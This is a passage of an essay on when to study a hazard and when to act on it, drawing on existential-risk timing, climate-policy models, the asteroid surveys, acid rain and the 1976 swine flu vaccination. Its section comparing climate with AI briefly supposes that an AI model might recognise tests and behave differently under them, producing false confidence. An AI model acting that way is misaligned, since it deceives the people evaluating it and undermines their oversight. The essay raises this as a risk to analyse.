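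A limit on how far people can reverse their past consumption also favours caution. When γ is above 1, this works against the first result, and the total effect can go either way. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives the old intuition more support, reporting that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A danger may still be bad enough to justify strong measures today. But the expectation that we will know more later is not by itself an argument for or against them, unless one choice is final and the other keeps every option open.

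### Which work to do early

So far the decision maker has chosen between one study and one safeguard, but a group working on a danger for decades has many kinds of work to schedule. Toby Ord considered that problem in his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Ord's main reason for leaving work until later is "nearsightedness". People see distant problems poorly, so someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that the industry would have done the same work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

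Other work gains from an early start:

- Course setting, which means finding out whether a group is working on the right problem. The sooner it changes direction, the less effort it wastes.
- Lasting improvements in skill or organisation, because people have longer to use them.
- Growth. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work by other people, although growing too fast can damage a movement.
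- Research that has to happen in stages. More staff can't always shorten a long sequence of steps, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

Much risk research is course setting, so Ord's argument supports doing it early and leaving most direct mitigation until the danger is closer. He allowed exceptions for specialist work that has to start early to show whether a risk is credible, or to persuade other researchers to take it seriously.

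The argument depends on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He expected most of the risk to arrive in 25 to 35 years. Twelve of those years have passed, so recruiting a student who will be useful in fifteen years makes less sense now than it did in 2014.

Even in 2014 nobody knew the date, and a plan based on the most likely date can go badly wrong. In the two-world example, suppose the study takes three years and the best guess is that the danger is ten years away. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the full damage arrives before the study ends, the expected value of d is 0.3, although the best guess alone would put it at zero.

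Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered this uncertainty in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* and reached a conclusion more favourable to early mitigation. If a danger comes soon, only people already working on it can help, so each of them makes more difference than they would if many others had time to join.

He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller group. Let S be the case in which human-level AI comes within 20 years of 2015, and L the case in which it comes in the 50 years after that. The value of extra work on S, relative to L, is

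v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort it will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The colleagues thought early AI much less likely, but the product of the three medians is 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable.

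Cotton-Barratt then assumed the opposite, that work done today attracts more work later and the total keeps growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. In the median answer, the later problem had received three times as much, which makes work on the early case worth 0.22 × 3, or about two-thirds as much as work on the later one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

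There were few estimates, and they varied widely. Using the lowest answer to each question in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and using the highest gives about 150. He also warned that the logarithmic assumption was "doing quite a bit of work". His result supports paying attention to unlikely early dates more strongly than it supports any particular division of the budget.

He suspected that people would neglect those dates for a less respectable reason, the fear of looking foolish. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1 per cent chance that AI arrives soon will very probably look foolish at the end, even if the preparation was sensible. In *Broad Timelines*, a later essay, Ord likewise argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates and spread their collective work across it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* goes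 further and concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

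## What does climate policy show about waiting for better science?

In the early 1990s, governments had to decide how far to cut greenhouse-gas emissions before scientists could tell them how much the planet would warm. Many people wanted to wait for better science. More than thirty years have passed, long enough to compare what analysts hoped to learn with what they did learn.

*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) splits climate policy into two decisions. Governments would choose a policy for 1992 to 2002 and then choose again with better knowledge. The first policy could be moderate, with energy conservation only, or aggressive, with conservation and a switch to other fuels. In the second period, governments would take the cheapest path that kept warming below whatever limit then seemed best.

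Which start was cheaper depended on that limit and on climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average global temperature if carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

| Climate sensitivity | The aggressive start is cheaper if the limit on warming is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |

In 1994 the same researchers, Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt, published cost estimates from a similar model in *The Impact of Potential Abrupt Climate Changes on Near-Term Policy Choices*. For a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C and a warming limit of 3°C, they estimated that all cuts up to 2100 would cost $13 billion a year after a moderate start and $22 billion a year after an aggressive one. If the limit were 1.5°C, the aggressive start would cost $227 billion a year and the moderate start about $23 billion a year more.

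The 1992 study concluded that waiting ten years to go beyond conservation might add only a small fraction to the total cost. But starting too gently wastes $23 billion a year if the limit proves to be 1.5°C, while starting too aggressively wastes $9 billion if it proves to be 3°C. If those were the only possible limits, the aggressive start would have the lower expected cost whenever the probability of the tighter limit was above 9/(9 + 23), or about 0.28. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments chose a limit "well below" 2°C. By the 1992 figures, the aggressive start would have been cheaper with such a limit for any climate sensitivity of 2.5°C or more.

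Delay looked cheap partly because one year's emissions add little to the gas already in the air, and the climate takes decades to respond. But the model also assumed that governments would know the sensitivity and the right limit after ten years, which Lempert and colleagues admitted was almost certainly too optimistic. Even the moderate start required the world to use 30 per cent less energy per unit of economic output within twenty years, and it was stricter than American policy at the time.

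The 1994 paper also tested sudden changes in the climate, such as the oceans and forests absorbing almost no carbon dioxide once warming reached 1.5°C. With a sensitivity of 2.5°C and a limit of 3°C, that change raised the cost after a moderate start from $13 billion to $31 billion a year. The gap between the two starts fell only from $9 billion to $7 billion. But governments in the model could see the change coming and adjust. Lempert and colleagues wrote that the less policymakers expect to predict such changes, the more they should favour aggressive early cuts.

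### Using the time to prepare

Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, thought the debate over emission targets overlooked more important work. They wanted governments to develop cleaner technology, reform institutions and give technical aid to developing countries, so that the world could make large cuts later if it had to. These measures would make later action cheaper, but they are not risk research, because they would not show how bad climate change was going to be.

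The 1994 model gives an idea of how much that might be worth. Lempert and colleagues supposed that a research programme would shrink the cost gap between clean and fossil-fuel equipment by 2 per cent a year. If the savings began in 2012, they roughly halved the total cost of cutting emissions, whichever start governments had chosen. If they began in 2002, they cut about another 15 per cent when the limit on warming was low. Lempert and colleagues chose the 2 per cent arbitrarily and assumed that the programme itself would cost little, so these figures estimate the value of research if it succeeds and are not evidence that it would.

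### When future learning changes today's choice

The 1992 study compared two policies in a world where governments were sure to learn, but it did not examine whether the prospect of learning should affect the first decision. *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy* (Webster 2000, published as a journal article in 2002) addressed that question by comparing two decision makers with the same uncertainty today. One will know how harmful climate change is before choosing again, and the other will know no more than now. If the same policy is best for both today, the prospect of learning is no reason to do more or less.

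Let x₁ be emissions in the first period, x₂ emissions in the second, and θ the unknown severity of the damage. Suppose that the costs in the second period split into two separate parts:

C₂(x₁, x₂, θ) = g(x₁, θ) + h(x₂, θ)

The first part is the lasting damage from today's emissions, and the second is the cost of whatever the government does later. If the government learns θ before it acts again, the expected later cost is E[min h(x₂, θ)]. If it doesn't, the expected cost is min E[h(x₂, θ)], which is at least as high. Learning can therefore lower the later cost, but x₁ appears in neither expression, so the best level of emissions today is the same in both cases.

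According to Webster, future learning affects today's choice only if today's emissions change the marginal cost of later emissions (the cost of one more unit). He calls such a change an interaction between the periods. If ∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0, there is no interaction, even if today's emissions do great harm for centuries.

An interaction can push in either direction. Suppose, for example, that a country could cut one ton of emissions this decade and four tons next decade, at $40 a ton. Each ton is equally likely to do $10 or $50 of damage, so the average is $30.

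With no interaction, the country should not cut this decade's ton of emissions, because the cut would cost $40 and avoid an expected $30 of damage. This holds whether or not the country will know the damage before next decade.

Now suppose that cutting the first ton teaches engineers how to cut later tons for $32 each. If the country will learn nothing more about the damage, it still should not cut, because $32 is more than the expected damage of $30. But if it will know the damage by next decade, it can use the lower price in the case where damage is $50. That saves $8 on each of four tons with probability 0.5, or $16 on average. This exceeds the $10 expected loss on the first ton, so a country that will learn the damage should cut that ton now.

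Finally, suppose that the only way to cut emissions is a $130 plant that removes one ton this decade and four the next. Building it now avoids an expected $150 of damage, for a gain of $20. Building it next decade without knowing more would lose $10 on average. If the country will learn the true damage first, however, it should wait and build only if the damage is $50 a ton. That gains $70 with probability 0.5, or $35 on average, which is more than the $20 from building now.

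| What a cut today does to later cuts | Best choice if nobody will learn more | Best choice if the damage will be known next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Don't cut now | Don't cut now |
| Makes them cheaper | Don't cut now | Cut now |
| Pays for them in advance | Build now | Wait |

Webster compares two regrets to explain whether the prospect of learning favours stricter or looser policy now. A government will regret what it spent on early cuts if it learns that damage is mild, and will regret having done too little if it learns that damage is severe. When expected damage is low but carries a small chance of disaster, the second regret tends to dominate and the prospect of learning favours stricter policy. When expected damage is high but has a small chance of being mild, the prospect of learning tends to favour looser policy.

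He then tried a climate and economic model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with three unknowns: climate sensitivity, how quickly the oceans take up heat and carbon, and how much economic damage warming does. He gave the worse value of each a probability of 0.2. Learning the true values mattered a great deal to later policy. Compared with a government that learned nothing, one that learned them would allow higher emissions with probability 0.8 and lower emissions with probability 0.14. But for the first decade, the best policy in both cases was no controls.

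Webster had to choose probabilities far from what experts believed to make the two first-decade policies differ. In one such case, he set the probabilities of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean uptake at 0.85 each, and the probability of high damage between 0.95 and 0.975. Learning then favoured stricter early limits. Extending the first period to forty years, or varying the discount rate from 0 to 10 per cent, almost never made the policies differ.

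The model contained very little interaction between periods. When Webster added a rough interaction, in which early limits on emissions made later cuts cheaper, learning began to affect early policy. It favoured stricter early policy when expected damage was moderate and looser early policy when expected damage was high. He concluded that existing models could not settle whether learning should affect near-term policy, because they left out the processes that might make it matter, such as a shift in ocean circulation or regulation making technology cheaper.

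"No controls" therefore followed from the model's estimates of costs and damages, not from the prospect of learning. Webster thought the same was true of the public debate. People who expected mild damage and expensive cuts argued for waiting, and people who expected the reverse argued for acting, but both groups could agree about how much scientists would learn.

### The case for delay, and a consensus against it

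By 2006 many of the researchers who had built these models rejected the argument for waiting. *Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the latest work and reported a clear consensus that the prospect of learning "does not support the postponement of emissions reductions today." Its 17 authors included Schlesinger, from the 1992 study, and Webster. They also included Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph, whose models had found that learning made almost no difference to early policy.

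A government can accept the consensus that future learning is no excuse for delay and still believe that cutting emissions now costs more than it is worth. Many economic models supported that belief. Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, noted that such studies had generally recommended little or no early reduction, because governments could adopt stricter policies later if climate change proved serious. The Bush administration, which wanted to put off compulsory cuts for at least a decade, also cited scientific uncertainty.

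Webster doubted that governments could change course so easily. In 1947, countries signed a treaty to remove trade barriers, and after fifty years of work they were still far from free trade. If cutting emissions takes similar institutions, a government that does nothing for twenty years can't suddenly make all the necessary cuts the year after. Once he allowed for this, larger early cuts became worthwhile. The difficulty of changing policy creates an interaction between periods, because what a government does now affects how much it can do later. It is also a reason to avoid an overly strict policy, which would be hard to relax.

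In simulations with DICE, a widely used economic model of climate change, the effect of learning also depends strongly on whether the planner is balancing costs against damages or keeping warming below a fixed ceiling. A ceiling automatically creates an interaction between current and later emissions, because each ton emitted now leaves less room for emissions later. If the climate proves very sensitive, there may be hardly any room left.

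Not every economist thinks these considerations favour early action. In 2020 Pindyck still considered the net effect of the two irreversibilities, lasting pollution and unrecoverable spending, ambiguous. Kolstad and Ulph had argued earlier, as Webster explained in his 2000 report, that lasting pollution constrains a later government only if it wants to undo past emissions by removing carbon from the air, and not if it only wants to emit less from then on.

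Pindyck disagrees with O'Neill's group less than it may seem. An ambiguous net effect is not a general reason to wait, but anyone arguing for large early emissions cuts still has to show that the expected damage justifies them.

### Forty years spent measuring one number

All these models assumed that somebody would eventually learn the truth, often within ten or twenty years. Climate sensitivity is a good test of that assumption, because scientists have tried to measure it for decades. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, gave the same range in 1990. The IPCC raised the lower end of its likely range to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. It did not narrow the likely range substantially until 2021,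 when it put sensitivity between 2.5 and 4°C.

Scientists took 42 years to halve the width of the range. In that time, people released more than half of all the carbon dioxide they had ever produced by burning fossil fuels. A government that decided in 1979 to wait for a clearly better estimate would have been waiting while all of that carbon dioxide was released.

The delay had more to do with how the oceans absorb heat than with a lack of effort. They absorb it slowly, so the warming seen so far is only part of the eventual warming. It is hard to tell from a temperature record alone whether the climate is sensitive and the oceans take up heat fast, or the climate is less sensitive and the oceans take it up slowly. Other measurements help, such as sea level, which rises as water warms and expands.

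The oceans' slow response also delays evidence of high climate sensitivity more than evidence of low sensitivity. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) attributes a larger share of the eventual warming to this slow response when sensitivity is high, so the next few decades of observations would reveal less of the warming to come. Waiting for the evidence would therefore take longest in the case where delay does the most harm.

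According to the same work, warming by the end of this century depends mainly on the faster part of the climate's response, which scientists can pin down much sooner than the final temperature. End-of-century warming may also be more useful to a government planning sea walls or power stations. Researchers have focused on the final temperature for forty years partly because it was convenient to compare between models. A funder who had started with the decision the research was meant to inform might have funded the work in a different order.

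Governments also made their main decisions before the range narrowed. They adopted a climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the likely range was no narrower than it had been in 1979. When it did narrow, in 2021, the implication for policy was not obvious. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, calculate that the narrower range would have made a policymaker who took it at face value less willing to act. But a policymaker who combined it with her earlier beliefs might have become more willing, especially if she had found the previous report unconvincing.

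### Negative learning

New evidence can also take scientists further from the truth for a time, which climate researchers call "negative learning". It usually happens when scientists use a model that leaves out something important, so that more data make them more certain of the wrong answer.

The ozone layer is the best-known example. In the 1970s chemists showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In the early 1980s they lowered their estimates of the eventual loss after getting better data on the chemical reactions. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, researchers had expected losses at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, and nobody had anticipated that Antarctica's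 unusual weather would combine with the chemistry to cause the damage.

The fallible study from the two-world example can produce the same effect. Suppose the danger is real, but the study has a blind spot that makes it give the all-clear every time it is repeated. Someone starts with a 0.2 probability of danger and believes that each study is independent and 80 per cent reliable. She will lower her estimate to 0.06 after one all-clear, 0.015 after two and 0.004 after three. By then she has no reason to pay for a safeguard and will probably see little point in a fourth study. Simulations of negative learning in climate policy have also ended in mistaken decisions and large losses to society.

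This possibility weakens the case for studying first, but on average a well-designed study still helps someone who understands its limits. A missing process does not show up in the error bars, so a narrowing range doesn't by itself show that scientists are getting closer to the truth. Agreement between methods that could fail for different reasons is better evidence. The IPCC's 2021 estimate had that advantage because it combined recent temperatures with records of ancient climates and studies of physical processes such as cloud formation.

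### Cutting emissions as an experiment

Cutting emissions can also produce knowledge about the climate, as time and scientists' measurements do. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2015), Sweder van Wijnbergen and Tim Willems argue that even people who doubt that humans are warming the planet have a reason to cut emissions before scientists know the cause, because the cuts would help reveal it. If people emit less and warming slows, the sceptic has evidence that emissions were responsible. If warming continues regardless, she has evidence for a natural cause and can abandon the cuts.

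A large increase in emissions would also be informative, but if emissions do cause warming, it would leave behind gases that nobody could easily remove. A government can reverse a cut the following year. The sceptic's own uncertainty therefore gives her a reason to reduce emissions. Cutting emissions would reveal something that carrying on as before would not, whereas propping the wall of the cracked house hid the movement that the owner wanted to measure.

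However, the experiment is slow. A modest cut in emissions changes the stock of greenhouse gas only slightly, and natural variation in temperature could mask the result for decades. The experiment has also become less valuable as other evidence has accumulated. In 2021 the IPCC called human influence on warming "unequivocal", and someone who accepts that has almost nothing left to learn about the cause. The argument was strongest for people who had real doubts and were willing to change their minds, not for those who promoted doubt to protect an industry.

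### How far the comparison with AI holds

Webster's condition also applies to AI. A government can't decide whether to regulate now just from the fact that researchers will know more about AI in two years. It also has to ask whether acting now would change the cost of acting later, and for AI it often would. A regulator that trains inspectors this year can enforce a strict rule sooner if one proves necessary. Businesses that build their products around an unrestricted model will find a later restriction more expensive. Both are reasons to start early. But a licensing system that would be hard to dismantle resembles the $130 plant, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait before creating one.

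Negative learning may be a greater problem for AI than for the climate, because a model might behave differently when tested, while measuring temperature doesn't change it. A model that recognises tests could pass one after another and create the same false confidence as the three all-clears.

The comparison between climate and AI is weakest on speed. In 1992, delaying emissions cuts seemed likely to do little harm because greenhouse gases build up gradually and the oceans slow the warming. AI has no such buffer, since a company can give millions of people a model with a new and dangerous ability in a single day. Climate sensitivity is also much the same now as it was in 1979, so old measurements are still useful, whereas evidence about one AI model starts to go out of date when the next appears.

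But some things that take decades for the climate take weeks or less for AI. Researchers can test a model without waiting for an ocean to warm. A company can restrict a model on its own computers within hours, while Lempert and colleagues assumed that a power plant would run for thirty years. In terms of the two-world example, d, the share of the benefit lost by waiting, may therefore be high, while f, the share of the cost already spent when the answer arrives, may be low. In that case, doing both cost much less than any other order. This would not be true for a safeguard that takes years to build. A company also cannot restrict a model whose weights it has already published.

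## Which hazards were studied first, and how did that turn out?

The United States deliberately paid for years of research on asteroids and acid rain before it paid for much mitigation of either. The asteroid search cost about $4 million a year for most of its first decade and achieved what its planners hoped. The acid rain programme cost more than ten times as much per year, and people still disagree about whether it helped Congress write a law or helped opponents delay one.

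### Counting the asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could cause worldwide devastation. In 1992 a NASA workshop concluded that a thorough survey could find most objects of that size near the Earth's orbit within a decade. A committee of the House of Representatives asked for such a catalogue in 1994. According to SpaceRef (2000), NASA committed in May 1998 to finding 90 per cent of these objects in ten years. The search became known as the Spaceguard Survey.

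Astronomers missed the deadline by about two years. They had found roughly 85 per cent by 2009 and passed 90 per cent at the end of 2010. NASA JPL's *WISE Revises Numbers of Asteroids Near Earth* reports 911 known objects out of an estimated 981, or 93 per cent.

NASA spent about $100 million on near-Earth objects between 1998 and 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). That total includes several years of larger budgets after the search had moved on to smaller objects. Research on defending the Earth received far less, well under $1 million a year according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010).

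The National Research Council reported that expected deaths from asteroid impacts had fallen from more than 1,000 a year before the survey to 91 a year once astronomers had found 85 per cent of the large objects. These are averages over many thousands of years, most of which would have few deaths or none. The estimate fell because astronomers learned that the large asteroids they had found would miss Earth for at least the next century. The survey had no effect on the asteroids' paths, and the Council compared it to looking both ways before crossing a street.

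Better telescopes explain only part of the fall. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) predicted that a risk of about 300 casualties a year would remain after the survey. The later figure of 91 is lower mainly because researchers had since revised their estimates of how many mid-sized asteroids exist and how much damage their tsunamis would do. The Council warned that the tsunami revision might not be justified.

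Waiting for the survey was safe because large impacts are rare. By the Council's rough estimate, a one-kilometre object strikes every 700,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a ten-year survey was about 1 in 70,000. In the two-world example, that would make d, the share of the benefit lost by waiting, almost zero. There was also little else to spend the money on, because mitigation had to wait for the survey to find an asteroid to deflect, apart from general precautions such as the food stockpile in Barrett's model.

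The search for smaller asteroids has gone much worse. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The 2003 team had estimated that a search on this scale would cost $236 million to $397 million and reduce the remaining risk to below 30 casualties a year. For five years the White House requested no new money for the search and Congress provided none. By April 2025 astronomers had found only about 45 per cent of them, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). A $1.6 billion space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should speed up the search, but NASA has until June 2028 to launch it and may need another 12 years to reach 90 per cent, about 20 years after the deadline.

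NASA eventually paid for mitigation too. Its planetary defence budget reached $150 million a year, 40 times the 2009 figure, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. In 2022, in the first test of asteroid deflection, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit.

### A 3 per cent chance of impact

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Later measurements put its width at about 60 metres. An object about that size or somewhat smaller flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908.

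Two international groups handle such warnings. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects the astronomers who track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would have to respond. The daily odds in the table come partly from Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all*.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth | Response |
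|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | IAWN issues a formal warning two days later |
| Early February | 1.9% | SMPAG decides to keep monitoring |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Astronomers keep observing |
| 19 February | 1.5% | Astronomers keep observing |
| 20 February | 0.28% | IAWN gives the all-clear four days later |

The odds rose before they fell because of how astronomers narrow down an orbit. Early observations leave a long line of places where the asteroid could be on the day it might hit, with the Earth somewhere along it. If the line is 80 Earth-widths long and every point on it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 in 80, or about 1.2 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 32 widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1 per cent. Once further observations shorten the line enough that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

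The rise from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent was therefore no reason to expect a further rise. If the estimate was sound, there was a 97 per cent chance that more observations would eventually rule out an impact.

Waiting was clearly right in February 2025. Astronomers could observe the asteroid with existing telescopes and expected to learn much more within weeks. The possible impact was almost eight years away, so waiting those weeks would leave nearly as much time for a mission. Starting to build a spacecraft at once would probably have wasted money.

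At a meeting on 4 February, the warning network agreed to issue another formal notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 per cent (its threshold for planning on the ground), fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view around April (IAWN, 2025). Each of these conditions was a trigger, an observation specified in advance that sets off a planned action.

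Astronomers did not expect to see the asteroid from the ground again until about June 2028. Barbee (2025) examined possible missions in August 2025, when the remaining concern was a collision with the Moon. The best opportunities to send a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid were in late 2028. Deflecting it looked impractical, but a spacecraft could break it up if launched between about late 2029 and early 2032.

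If the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth had still been 3 per cent in April 2025, space agencies would probably have had to start building an inspection craft before they could get a better estimate from the ground. Building the craft while waiting for that estimate would have made more sense than only waiting for three years. The National Research Council warned in 2010 that changing an asteroid's orbit can take so long that governments must start before they are sure it will hit. Without a plan to act at some probability well below certainty, they could wait until it was too late.

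Astronomers didn't have to wait until 2028 to find out whether the asteroid would hit the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope, the only observatory still able to see the asteroid, observed it twice in February 2026. NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact, which it had previously given a 4.3 per cent chance, and predicted that the asteroid would miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. The estimate changed because astronomers now knew the asteroid's orbit more precisely, not because the orbit had shifted.

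Other asteroids may be found too late to study first, or not found at all. In 2019 astronomers discovered one between 60 and 130 metres wide on the day it passed the Earth at less than the Moon's distance. In simulations cited by the National Research Council, more than 10 per cent of the objects over 50 metres wide that hit the Earth within 50 years did so before anyone had found them. Many others would be found only weeks or months before impact, which leaves time to evacuate people but not to move the asteroid.

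### Ten years of research on acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, largely from burning fossil fuels, turn into acids in the air. It can make lakes too acidic for fish. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) and gave it ten years to study the causes and effects. Twelve federal agencies took part, and the program cost about $500 million.

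The findings contained "something to upset everyone", according to Reason's *No Pap* (1990). Industrial pollution caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, although fossil-fuel companies had denied it. But only 4 per cent of the sampled lakes were acidic, and researchers found no evidence that acid rain harmed crops.

Congress was debating what to do before the programme finished. J. Laurence Kulp, the programme's former research director, wrote in early 1990 that several bills, including President Bush's, would launch a "crash effort" to cut sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations by about 10 million tons a year, or roughly half. The Clean Air Act Amendments became law that November.

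Supporters credit the research with making the law possible. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* calls the programme a model of cooperation between science and government and describes the amendments as its legacy. Critics saw the research as a way to postpone the law, because the Reagan administration had spent much of the 1980s answering calls for controls with calls for more research. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls* praises the researchers' science but finds important gaps in their assessment of costs and benefits, the part of the work that mattered most for policy.

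Both accounts are partly right. The research probably helped Congress decide what the law should target. It showed that pollution could travel hundreds of miles across state borders and that power stations produced two-thirds of the sulphur dioxide, which supported a national limit on power stations. It is harder to argue that the law's supporters needed to wait for the findings on damage. If anything, those findings supported a smaller cut, and Congress still chose to cut emissions by about half. For legislators who would have voted for the law anyway, the findings had no value in the EVSI sense, however good the science was.

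Waiting also let older power stations keep polluting, because the controls required since 1979 applied only to new ones. Each year of delay could mean up to 10 million tons of sulphur dioxide emissions that the eventual law would have prevented. The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program later listed damage to public health, forests and coastal waters among the effects of this pollution, so a count of acidic lakes was a poor measure of the harm delay could do.

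After Congress acted, power companies cut their emissions by more than the law required and at a fraction of the predicted cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. Researchers could not have learned this by sampling more lakes. They had to see how companies responded to a limit on emissions, and a modest limit in the early 1980s might have revealed some of it sooner. After 1990 Congress combined regulation with research, keeping the programme going to report on how well the law worked.

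### Would AI meet the same conditions?

Two cases can't prove a general rule, but four differences help to explain why studying first worked better for asteroids.

| Condition | Large asteroids and 2024 YR4 | Acid rain | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard stays the same during the study | Very nearly | No, pollution continues to do damage | No, new models appear within months |
| The question has a clear answer | Yes, the asteroid will hit or miss | Only in part, because people disagree about how much damage justifies a cut | Sometimes, for one ability of one model |
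| There is a deadline | Yes for 2024 YR4, which had a known date | For the research, but not for a decision | Not for the danger, but a product has a release date |
| Somebody is ready to use the result | Yes, with agreed thresholds | Congress could act, but had no agreed response | Some developers are, for their own models |

AI meets the first condition least well. Once astronomers have calculated that a large asteroid won't hit the Earth for a century, they can stop treating it as a threat for that period, but a reassuring result from an AI test covers only the model tested.

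Whether a question has a clear answer depends on how narrow it is. "Can this model help a novice make a biological weapon?" is closer to the asteroid question than "How dangerous is AI?" is, but several developers still could not rule out such help in 2025. More tests of a model may leave its developer just as unsure, whereas astronomers could expect more observations to answer their question.

Nobody knows when an AI system will first be able to cause a catastrophe, so a government can't work backwards from that date as space agencies did from December 2032. A developer can set its own deadline by refusing to release a model until testing is complete. For harms that depend on release, d is then close to zero, although customers have to wait for any benefits from the model. Delaying release doesn't protect against harm from a model that the company is already using internally.

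The last condition takes years of preparation. NASA had no official procedure for warning of an asteroid impact in 2014. It had one by the time asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared, and NASA (2025) credited the smooth response to decades of work on technology and institutions. Developers that have already decided which test results would make them hold back a model are in a similar position. A government that pays for tests without deciding what it would do about a bad result is more like Congress in the 1980s. It could receive excellent research and still have to argue about regulation from the start.

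## What do pandemics show about acting on thin evidence?

The asteroid survey and the acid rain programme each had a decade to produce answers, but health officials who find a new influenza virus in February may have only until the autumn. In 1976 the American government was in that position and chose to act at once. It vaccinated about 45 million people, and the expected pandemic did not occur.

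### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and several others had a virus normally seen in pigs, similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918. Blood tests later showed that it had infected more than 200 recruits, so it was passing from person to person. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. But investigators searched the surrounding towns, other camps and other countries, and found no other human cases apart from those they could trace to pigs.

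On 10 March a panel of experts agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, but they didn't discuss those figures at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued in a memorandum that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford accepted the plan later that month.

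Vaccination began on 1 October. As Neustadt and Fineberg recount in *Starting and Stopping*, a chapter of their 1978 report on the campaign, a Minnesota doctor reported in late November that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. More reports followed, and officials halted the campaign on 16 December. By then there had been only one new case of swine flu that nobody could trace directly to pigs.

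A national count, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979), found 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome that winter, 532 of whom had recently had the vaccine. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in the whole campaign. No ordinary trial would have detected this, because the expected number of extra cases in a trial of 3,000 people would have been 0.03. Officials could find so rare an effect only by vaccinating millions of people.

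Sencer and Millar (2006), who both led the campaign, argue in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed this risk if the virus had been spreading. It wasn't, so the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh the harm.

### Making a vaccine and giving it

The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to draw lessons from the affair. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) argue that Sencer combined two decisions that should have been separate. The decision to make a vaccine was urgent because manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the year's production and would soon slaughter the roosters. But nobody had to decide in the same two weeks whether to vaccinate the entire population.

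The government could have ordered the vaccine, planned its distribution and waited. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, could then have started the vaccinations. Waiting would have saved little money, because the vaccine was about $100 million of the $134 million Sencer requested. The advantage would have been delaying the injections, which nobody could reverse.

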